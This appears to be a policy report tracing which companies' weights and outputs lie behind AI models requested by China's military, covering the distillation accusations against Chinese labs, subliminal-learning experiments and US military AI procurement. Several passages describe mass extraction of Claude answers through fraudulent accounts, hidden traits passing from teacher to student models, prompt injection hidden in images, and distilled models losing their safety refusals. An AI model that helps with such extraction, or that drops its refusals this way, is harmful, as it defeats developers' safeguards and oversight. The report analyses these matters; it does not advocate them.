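Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax all report pretraining their main models themselves. Zhipu and Tsinghua published a large GLM model in 2022, before Meta released the first LLaMA. DeepSeek-V3 is larger than any Llama model Meta had released when V3 came out and has a different internal design, so it cannot be a simple fine-tune of one. Outsiders can check such claims with the weight tests described earlier.

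A model family's name doesn't always identify the company that pretrained the model. Moonshot built Kimi-Dev-72B, a 2025 programming model, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A military buyer who asked for "Kimi" could have received a model Alibaba had pretrained, though both companies are Chinese.

The DeepSeek name is an even less reliable guide to a model's origin. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described six smaller models it had made by distillation. It fine-tuned existing models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 training examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems with worked solutions. The last column of the table gives the share of problems each model solved per attempt, averaged over many attempts, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition.

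| DeepSeek's model | Starting weights | Who pretrained them | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Alibaba | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 70.0% |
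| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek | 79.8% |

If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they contained 4 billion tokens. Meta had pretrained its third generation of Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 3,750 times as many. The 70B model therefore learned most of its facts from text that Meta chose, but it learned much of its method for working through problems from DeepSeek.

The size in a model's name helps identify its base. A "DeepSeek 32B" is built on Alibaba's Qwen. "DeepSeek 8B" meant a model built on Llama until late May 2025, when DeepSeek released another 8B model built on Qwen3. The only 70B version is built on Llama. DeepSeek's own model closest to that size has 67 billion weights and dates from 2023.

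### The request for "DeepSeek-70B"

The May 2025 request in the table of notices came from a PLA research laboratory, which wanted the sixteen H100 chips for research using "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B, apparently on how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. McFaul and Bresnick cite the request as evidence that the PLA wants American chips and do not discuss the origins of "DeepSeek-70B". The name very probably refers to R1-Distill-Llama-70B, since DeepSeek had no other 70B model. If so, the laboratory wanted to use a DeepSeek model built on Meta's weights, possibly without realising it.

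The number of chips suggests that the laboratory wanted to fine-tune the 70B model as well as run it. The model's weights need about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, and sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 1,280. Fine-tuning all the weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes, which would just about fit. This is a guess, because the laboratory might equally have wanted to serve many users or run the full R1.

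DeepSeek states on its release page that the 70B model comes from a model under the Llama 3.3 licence, so using it for military research would break Meta's ban on military use.

Llama 3.3, the model that the PLA laboratory wanted, may also share an ancestor with an American military system, Defense Llama, which Scale AI built on Llama 3. That depends on whether Meta carried weights over from Llama 3 to Llama 3.3, a later release in the same generation. Researchers could test this with the public Llama files, but they would still not know whether the laboratory ever received its chips or ran the model.

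The laboratory had an easy alternative in the Qwen-based 32B model, which did slightly better on the mathematics competition and needs less than half the memory. The 70B model did slightly better on some other tests, but a buyer avoiding American weights would have lost very little performance.

No other notice quoted by McFaul and Bresnick, Cheung and Lau, Reuters or IANS gives a size that would identify Llama, but the others may not all refer to the full R1 or V3. Hardware can narrow the possibilities when a notice gives enough detail. A server with eight 64-gigabyte chips has 512 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for R1 at one byte per weight but easily enough for the 32B or 70B model. A supplier could make R1 fit by compressing its weights further, so this calculation gives only a probable answer. Unless the buyer or supplier names the exact model, "DeepSeek" in a military contract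 could mean weights from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta.

### From a request to regular use

McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" and "deploying" commercial language models, but their documents are requests, which cannot prove that the models were delivered or used.

The evidence closest to actual use comes from suppliers and defence companies. A Chinese contractor said it had supplied a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public sources, and Haver judged from this that the PLA was likely using DeepSeek for intelligence. The claim is stronger evidence than a purchase request, but Haver also warns that such companies have an incentive to exaggerate. In February 2025 NORINCO unveiled the P60, a combat-support vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour and that Reuters described as powered by DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 model was only weeks old, which left little time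 to build a driving system around it. A language model may have interpreted orders while other software drove the vehicle.

The best first-hand account comes from a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters. He said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. This is good evidence that Chinese weapons designers use DeepSeek, but the account does not cover combat units or specify which DeepSeek model the team used.

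Cheung and Lau report that Chinese police mainly use DeepSeek to draft documents and do other basic tasks. Official articles also describe DeepSeek models that would predict disorder and analyse crowds, but Cheung and Lau report that most such projects are pilots. Military use may well have started in the same way. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

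Tenders can also understate use, because DeepSeek's weights are free and a unit that already owns a suitable server can install them without seeking bids. The PLA has probably run Chinese language models in at least some offices and laboratories, since installing one costs little and so many buyers have asked for them. There is much less reason to believe commanders depend on them.

Military tenders that request DeepSeek's model do not prove that the company is helping the military, because a contractor can download and install the model without DeepSeek's knowledge. A US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and the official may have had secret evidence.

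### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

The case for direct contact with the PLA is stronger for Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party allege in Annex A of their November 2026 report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. IANS reports that the bureau's work is understood to include intercepting signals, cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

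The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, this phrase normally means that a judgement is plausible and credibly sourced, but not corroborated enough for high confidence. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. Their report has a classified annex, which may contain more about Zhipu.

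Anyone can download Zhipu's open-weight models, so the bureau did not need a visit to get one. The visitors might have wanted technical help, a specially trained version, early access to a new model or just a sales presentation. The subject matters because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified Zhipu's latest model as the most capable at cyber operations of any open-weight model yet released. If Zhipu made a private version for the bureau, outsiders could test only the related public model. The October 2024 request for GLM on an office network is better evidence of military demand for Zhipu's models, though for more routine work.

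### What the move away from Llama changes

A PLA unit that replaces a Llama-based assistant with DeepSeek's V3 or R1 removes Meta's weights from its system. This should also remove flaws specific to those weights, so an American who finds an attack on Llama can no longer assume it will work on the unit's assistant. American and Chinese models would still share the web text that both sides' developers used, along with anything DeepSeek's models learned from American models' answers, which is a separate dispute. A unit that chooses the 70B distilled version of R1 still uses Meta's weights, because that version was fine-tuned from Llama.

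Some Chinese security researchers wanted to move away from American models for political reasons as much as technical ones. In 2024, scholars at the People's Public Security University warned that ChatGPT, trained largely on English text, might bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. A domestic model reduces that risk from their point of view, but Haver points out that analysts who rely on models trained to conform with Communist Party ideology may produce less objective intelligence. American and Chinese models might then give different answers about Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with the facts.

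The change could also make PLA units more alike. If most of them build on DeepSeek or Qwen, a mistake in one base model could affect an intelligence office, a command post and a hospital at once. The May 2026 request for four model families would reduce this risk somewhat if staff used more than one.

American companies already use Chinese model weights, which are available outside China just as Meta's were available outside the United States. An American system and a PLA system built on the same version of Qwen share the same starting weights, even though neither contains anything from Llama.

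## Training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 contain none of Meta's weights, but DeepSeek may still have trained them on the outputs of American models. American companies and officials have accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers of training on answers from Claude, GPT and other closed models. The accusers have published counts of accounts and prompt-and-reply exchanges, but little of the evidence behind them. Some Chinese military researchers have also trained models on the outputs of American ones. These cases are better documented because the researchers wrote papers about them, but the known cases are few and small.

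### What a student learns from its teacher

In the simplest kind of distillation, the developer fine-tunes the student on the teacher's saved answers. Training makes the student more likely to predict each token of those answers, so it ends up answering similar prompts much as the teacher would. Its weights need not resemble the teacher's, because very different weights can produce the same text.

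A bare answer contains little about how the teacher reached it. If the question is how long a convoy needs to cover 2,700 nautical miles at 12.5 knots, the answer "nine days" gives the student only one fact, while the worked solution, 2,700 ÷ 12.5 = 216 hours, or nine days, gives it a method it can use for other convoys. Developers call these written steps a chain of thought, and Cheung counts this kind of reasoning among the most expensive capabilities to build.

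The student model can also write several answers for the teacher model to score against a list of criteria. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the student learns the teacher's standards more than its wording. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters in February 2026, described all distillation this way, though this is only one form of it.

The teacher's output probabilities contain the most information. Suppose a sentence begins "The fleet will probably", and the teacher gives "withdraw" a probability of 0.6, "wait" 0.3 and "attack" 0.1. A saved answer contains only one of these words, whereas the probabilities cover all three. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had the student write the text and trained it to reduce the gap between its own probabilities, p, and the teacher's, q. They measured the gap as the sum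 of p ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens. If the student gave the three words 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the gap would be −0.22 + 0 + 0.80, or about 0.58, and it would be zero if the two models gave identical probabilities.

Training a model on another model's token probabilities is also efficient. When Tang and colleagues used probabilities to pass on a preference, a few hundred different text samples, each reused several times, had about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000. But many closed services don't provide probabilities, and models from different companies usually divide text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to match. A Chinese developer training on an American model's outputs therefore probably has to rely mostly on text.

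### Hidden traits and shared base models

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from data that has no visible connection with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. Tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
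3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining replies, without telling it about the animal.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in a small Qwen model. Nief and colleagues produced it in Qwen for several more animals, using 10,000 number lists for each. For example, the share of the Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent.

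The wolf figure dropped to 12.9 per cent when Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction identifying the model as Qwen. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), so they call it an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in another small model while training all its weights.

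A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on numbers could pass on a fondness for cats. Suppose the model's numerical output is a + b, its fondness for cats is b, and both weights start at 0. Raising the teacher's b to 1 makes its output 1. A student with the same starting weights then trains to output 1 as well. Because both weights affect the output equally, training raises each to 0.5. The student has acquired half the teacher's fondness for cats without any data about cats. In a model from another family, fondness for cats might be a − b, and the same training would leave it at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

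Cloud and colleagues gave a more general version of this argument. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change, Δ. If training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size and J measures how strongly each output responds to each weight. Multiplying this step by Δ gives η|JΔ|², which cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The argument does not apply to a student that started from different weights.

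Several teams have since tested whether hidden traits can pass between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an American open model. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a tiger-loving OLMo teacher named tigers in 2.6 per cent of its answers, down from 8.4 per cent before training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a small effect using a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. A Llama student that had never named cats in 1,000 answers named them in a few per cent after training, while a Qwen student trained on the same data named them in 57 to 80 per cent.

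Tang and colleagues used families of small models with known training records and varied one part of the shared history at a time. They counted a run as a success only if the student's preference was stronger than that of every control student. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives their results for training on number sequences.

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
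|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is usually far weaker. There were exceptions, including one student in the fourth group that gained 61 points. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. In the Pythia models, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained, so much of the signal came from how often the teacher produced each number.

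Hidden skills seem to follow the same pattern. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher that was trained to count letters and reached 97.6 per cent accuracy. A student built on the same Qwen model got better at the task after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

This suggests that a student model from a rival family, such as Qwen learning from Claude, mostly learns what is in the teacher's answers. If Alibaba trained Qwen on code written by Claude, there is little reason to expect Qwen to pick up Claude's unrelated habits of judgement. But ordinary prose may transmit more than numbers do. Two other teams passed preferences between model families through natural-language text, even after filtering out direct references to those preferences. All these experiments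 involved simple traits and fairly small models, and none tested anything like a tendency to escalate a crisis.

### The accusations by OpenAI and Anthropic

In a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). Evidence of attempts to collect answers does not establish how many answers DeepSeek obtained or which of its models were trained on them.

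Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions |
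| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, use of software tools, coding, data analysis and image reading |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and use of software tools |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of these exchanges, and DeepSeek, which has attracted the most attention of the three, for less than 1 per cent.

Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a laboratory with "high confidence". It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

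These details make the account fairly convincing, but Anthropic did not publish the records that would let outsiders check it. The company competes with the three laboratories, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it had long supported. It could also see the requests more clearly than it could see how the laboratories used the answers. A laboratory might have used some answers to test its own products, or thrown them away. The case against MiniMax is the strongest because Anthropic says it observed the campaign from data collection to the launch of the resulting model.

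Anthropic also described how DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those topics. A model trained on Claude's outputs can still give very different answers from Claude about Chinese politics, because its developer chooses the prompts and decides which replies to keep.

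In June Anthropic made a larger accusation. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), it alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen division had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but each account averaged only about 26 a day, which a busy programmer might easily reach. The accusation therefore depends much more on evidence that the accounts were connected, and on the content of their requests, than on how heavily any one account was used.

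### What the exchanges amount to in tokens

The size of the campaigns in tokens depends on how long the answers were, which Anthropic did not publish. The table converts the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case into tokens and compares them with the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3. The count includes only Claude's answers, on the assumption that Alibaba kept all of them.

| Assumed length of an answer | Tokens in all the answers | Compared with Qwen3's corpus |
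|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 14.4 billion | 1 in 2,500 |
| 2,000 tokens | 57.6 billion | 1 in 625 |
| 10,000 tokens | 288 billion | 1 in 125 |

Even long answers would make up less than 1 per cent of the training corpus. At 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, or about one in 50,000 of the tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3. Claude therefore could not have supplied much of the knowledge of the world in either company's models.

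Fine-tuning data is a better comparison, because developers would normally use such answers for fine-tuning. There were 36 times as many Alibaba exchanges as the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its small R1 models. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a substantial set, since some researchers have had good results with 1,000 examples. Distilled answers could therefore greatly influence how a Chinese model reasons or writes code while adding very little to its general knowledge.

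At an assumed $15 per million tokens, and ignoring the cost of the prompts, 57.6 billion tokens of answers would cost about $860,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining a leading model. This is the basis for the complaint that distillation lets a competitor benefit from research it did not pay for, although the competitor still has to pay for its own pretraining.

### The White House memorandum and Kimi K3

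The US government adopted the companies' complaint on 23 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises the memorandum, NSTM-4, which the office sent to the heads of executive departments and agencies. In it, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, alleged that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to extract the capabilities of American models. Defense One noted that Kratsios named no companies in it.

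Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) misleadingly described the campaigns as breaking into American networks. The operators obtained answers through accounts, and nobody has alleged that they took Claude's or GPT's weights in this way. The article also reported Kratsios's view that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that Kratsios doubted whether the copies' abilities would last.

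Views differed on how exceptional the problem was. The day before the memorandum, Toner told senators that distillation was one type of misuse among many, along with scams and cyberattacks, and that companies had to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. The same day, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

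The argument intensified when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot claimed that the model matched leading Western ones such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Critics immediately attributed the model's performance to distillation, and the Trump administration made the same allegation. Moonshot denied it and credited its own innovations, as ChinaTechNews reported.

Both sides could be partly right. Moonshot could have invented better training methods and also used Claude's answers to train its models for coding or tool use. The weight tests described earlier cannot settle the question because they do not detect distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government had found American models' watermarks in many Chinese models. That would be good evidence if officials named the models and published the test results. Cheung treats chatbots that name the wrong maker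 as support for Bessent's claim, but such mistakes are not watermarks and can have other causes.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the American government's most detailed case in a joint cybersecurity advisory published on 8 September. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies linked 18 American models, including Fable 5, to Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3.

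The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. This is hard to believe by volume of text, since billions of distilled tokens are a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pretraining. It may be true of the later training that makes a base model good at programming or agentic tasks. Cheung, who does not dismiss the problem, calls the role of distilled Western models in Chinese AI "not decisive".

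CyberScoop lists Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled, but xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, months after DeepSeek released the first versions of V3 and R1, which made the company famous. Grok 4 could therefore have contributed only to later versions.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' objection that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. At the rough price used above, the 300 million tokens from Claude would have cost about $4,500, so the omitted cost was small unless DeepSeek collected far more data elsewhere. This estimate does not include what DeepSeek may have saved on its own research.

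The agencies also suggested that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to users they suspect of distilling their models. A Chinese model trained on those answers could acquire errors that the American model does not normally make, so the training link would be weaker evidence that the two models behave alike. The Next Web points out that innocent customers who fell under suspicion would receive the altered answers too.

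### China's replies

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, responded on 27 July that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and were "AI hegemonism". It argued that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones and already lead in some areas, such as front-end coding. Neither point rules out distillation, because fine-tuning takes much less time than pretraining, and a model trained on the outputs of several others, combined with its developer's own work, can beat any one of them at a particular task.

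The ministry also said that "many U.S. AI companies have distilled Chinese models", but it named no company and gave no evidence. It mentioned nearly 200 American start-ups that wanted to keep their access to Chinese open models. This does not support the claim, because running or adapting a Chinese model is different from training another model on its answers.

There is public evidence, however, that some American companies have distilled Chinese models. Nvidia named DeepSeek's R1 as a teacher in its 2025 paper on the Llama-Nemotron models. Like DeepSeek's own Llama-based models, these combine Meta's weights with reasoning examples from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation, whereas Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and forbids the distillation it alleges. The ministry is therefore right that distillation goes in both directions, but Nvidia's use of R1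 is not the conduct Washington complains about.

In a note on its translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), CSET observed that the ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. The ministry responded similarly to the September advisory, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes it as calling distillation a normal technical and commercial issue.

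Chinese academics have defended distillation in more detail, on legal and political grounds. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes it as a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft and a security threat. Han Shuo of Xiangtan University, whose article Cheung summarises, argues that copyright protects expression, not function, so American companies' bans on distillation are practically unenforceable. Han proposes a law that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners objected. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers over their training data.

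### Chinese military papers with American teachers

In late July, the Reuters report *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) described a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung had analysed more than 60 of them for the Jamestown Foundation, and Reuters found another two dozen cases with military links. The full report, carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, names two American teacher models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Cheung's article adds a third, OpenAI's InstructGPT.

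The clearest military case comes from PLA Unit 96941, where You Gang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write summaries of computer code, then trained smaller "student" models on the summaries. They reported in *Command Control & Simulation* in 2025 that GPT-3.5 and the student did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or concision. The student was meant to run entirely inside Chinese military networks.

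Reuters wrote that the unit had used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code. It also reported that the researchers trained a domestic model because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. These statements are hard to reconcile, since sending classified software to an American company would have defeated the purpose of the project. More likely, GPT-3.5 summarised ordinary code, and the researchers meant to use the domestic model, trained on those summaries, on secret code.

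The unit's identity is uncertain too. Reuters describes it as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, while Cheung suggests it may belong to the Rocket Force, because unit numbers starting with 96 are assigned to that service. In either case, summarizing code is a narrow task, and a model that learns it from GPT-3.5 does not also learn how GPT-3.5 answers questions about deterrence.

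The second case involves Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary internal-security force. In a 2024 paper on reasoning, Li Ronghan and colleagues had InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, produce eight responses to each question. They corrected the weaker ones by hand and reported that training on the results greatly improved their model. Because of these corrections, the model learned partly from people. Cheung points out that OpenAI now forbids national-security uses without approval, but the policies he cites date from 2025 and later, so they are not evidence that the researchers broke the rules in force at the time.

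Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training text for a classifier that they proposed using for social media monitoring and content moderation. A classifier only assigns text to categories, so it could reproduce Claude's criteria for those categories but not Claude's prose or advice. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not sell access to Claude in China.

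### Sorting the papers by teacher

Reuters and Jamestown have not published a breakdown of all 80-odd documents by teacher. The ones they describe fall into several groups.

| Teacher | Researchers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | PLA Unit 96941 | Trained small models to summarise code |
| GPT-3.5 | Guizhou Minzu University | Trained a model on reasoning for which several answers agreed |
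| InstructGPT | Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | Trained a model on partly corrected reasoning |
| Claude 3 Haiku | North University of China | Generated text to train a classifier |
| A larger image or security model, with no American teacher named | National University of Defence Technology, Academy of Military Science and China Electronics Technology Group | Shrank models to fit drones, tactical hardware and street cameras |
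| Several unnamed models | Air Force Engineering University and others | Built a stand-in model for testing attacks |
| None, or not relevant | Army Engineering University and others | Reviewed attacks on models or proposed defences against distillation |

Only four of the 80 documents are known to name an American model as the teacher, and the Guizhou paper has no stated military link. There may be more among the papers that neither organisation described. The 80 documents cover distillation in general, including uses such as shrinking an image model to run on a drone, which has no known connection with OpenAI or Anthropic.

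Some of Jamestown's citations also appear to be wrong. Cheung's article cites note 13 for the North University of China paper on Claude, but that note lists a work on prompt injection (hidden instructions in a model's input) in military command systems. That title fits the experiment cited at note 9, in which researchers hid commands in pictures of tanks and warships. Note 9 lists a paper on attacking watermarks, which fits the text at note 10. Note 10 lists a paper by Yin Zhaoyu and colleagues on classifying text with limited hardware, which is probably the Claude paper. The three notes seem to have been rotated, along with the authors' names in the text.

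Note 4 is a more serious problem. Cheung uses it as evidence that Chinese researchers try to conceal a model's origins. The cited paper's title refers to backdoors in federated learning, in which several participants train one model without pooling their data. Cheung's note describes the work as a way to make a tampered model harder to recognise. This is a real security issue, but it does not show anyone hiding that a Chinese model was trained on an American model's outputs.

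Cheung presents the Air Force Engineering University paper as research on tools for distilling closed models, but its title describes an attack method based on distillation. The researchers apparently distilled a stand-in model to practise attacks on it, not to build a useful assistant.

PLA researchers have begun to worry that the same technique threatens China. In January 2026 a group at the Army Engineering University proposed defences that would hide some of the information in a model's public outputs. None of the papers establishes that a model trained on the outputs of GPT or Claude is in military service. Cheung notes that the papers describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, so newer work may well exist, and secrecy would hide the most successful projects.

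### American teachers behind commercial Chinese models

The commercial route from American models to the PLA probably matters more than these papers. The PLA request of May 2026, described earlier, named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. Anthropic has accused the developers of all four of distilling Claude. If Anthropic is right, a unit that compares the four models to catch mistakes is using models that were all trained partly on Claude's outputs. They would still be more independent than four copies of one model, because they were pretrained separately.

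The request was for software development and AI agents, which were also the main targets of the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns. The models are therefore most likely to share habits in this kind of work. For example, they might all store passwords in the same insecure way or give up on a failed task in the same manner. There is much less reason to expect Claude to influence an assessment of Taiwan, since Anthropic did not report that anyone had collected Claude's answers on military affairs.

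Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It published no measurements, but the claim is plausible because a developer who wants useful answers has good reason to leave refusals out of the training data. If so, a Chinese military agent could write code much as Claude does but accept tasks that Claude would refuse.

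## American models in the US military and allied governments

The US military has bought GPT, Claude and Grok, which American officials say Chinese developers have distilled. The Pentagon's general AI portal offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Claude reached the military's classified networks before any of these, but the Pentagon has been trying to remove it since March 2026. Some American military software also contains Meta's Llama, though it is hard to tell how much of that software is still running. Allied governments buy several of the same products and often announce the purchases.

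### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, opened on 9 December 2025 with only Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that officials planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok soon afterwards. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. It never added Claude, because Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose.

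All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest category for sensitive but unclassified data. Much of the work at that level is paperwork, such as travel forms, contracts and supply records. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), officials from the Pentagon and OpenAI said they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. But the Pentagon lists planning and policy among the uses of its version of ChatGPT, so the models could influence some decisions too.

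The portal passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By early July it had almost 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about 3 million, according to Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Both totals include anyone who had ever tried it. In September, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than July's total, so use has clearly grown.

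It is less clear how much people rely on the portal. In May the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts over five months. The average user would have sent about three prompts a month if the total was 20 million, and only about 14 if it was 90 million.

The military versions run in a separate environment from the commercial ones, and OpenAI does not train its models on the data there. Preparing that environment for ChatGPT took months. A former defence official told Nextgov that one agency builds the environment while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out.

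The US military's models probably have much the same weights as the public versions. In *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), an official said the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That left little time for extra training, unless Google had started early. If the weights are the same, a Chinese analyst with an ordinary Gemini account could learn a good deal about how the military's assistant behaves, though nothing about the files it can search.

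The Air Force's Personnel Center suggested in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that staff could now get "a first, second and third opinion". The value of the extra opinions depends on how correlated their errors are. If three forecasts have errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the squared error as much as averaging 3 / (1 + 2ρ) independent forecasts would. At the average correlation of 0.77 in Spiro's forecasting study, three opinions are worth about 1.2 independent ones. For human forecasters, with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, three are worth between 1.9 and 2.5.

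The study did not cover Grok, and its questions were about future events. A second model may be much more useful for catching an error in a supply table than for judging whether a rival will back down.

### Agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that the agreements cover Impact Level 6, for classified data, and Impact Level 7, for top secret and other highly sensitive material.

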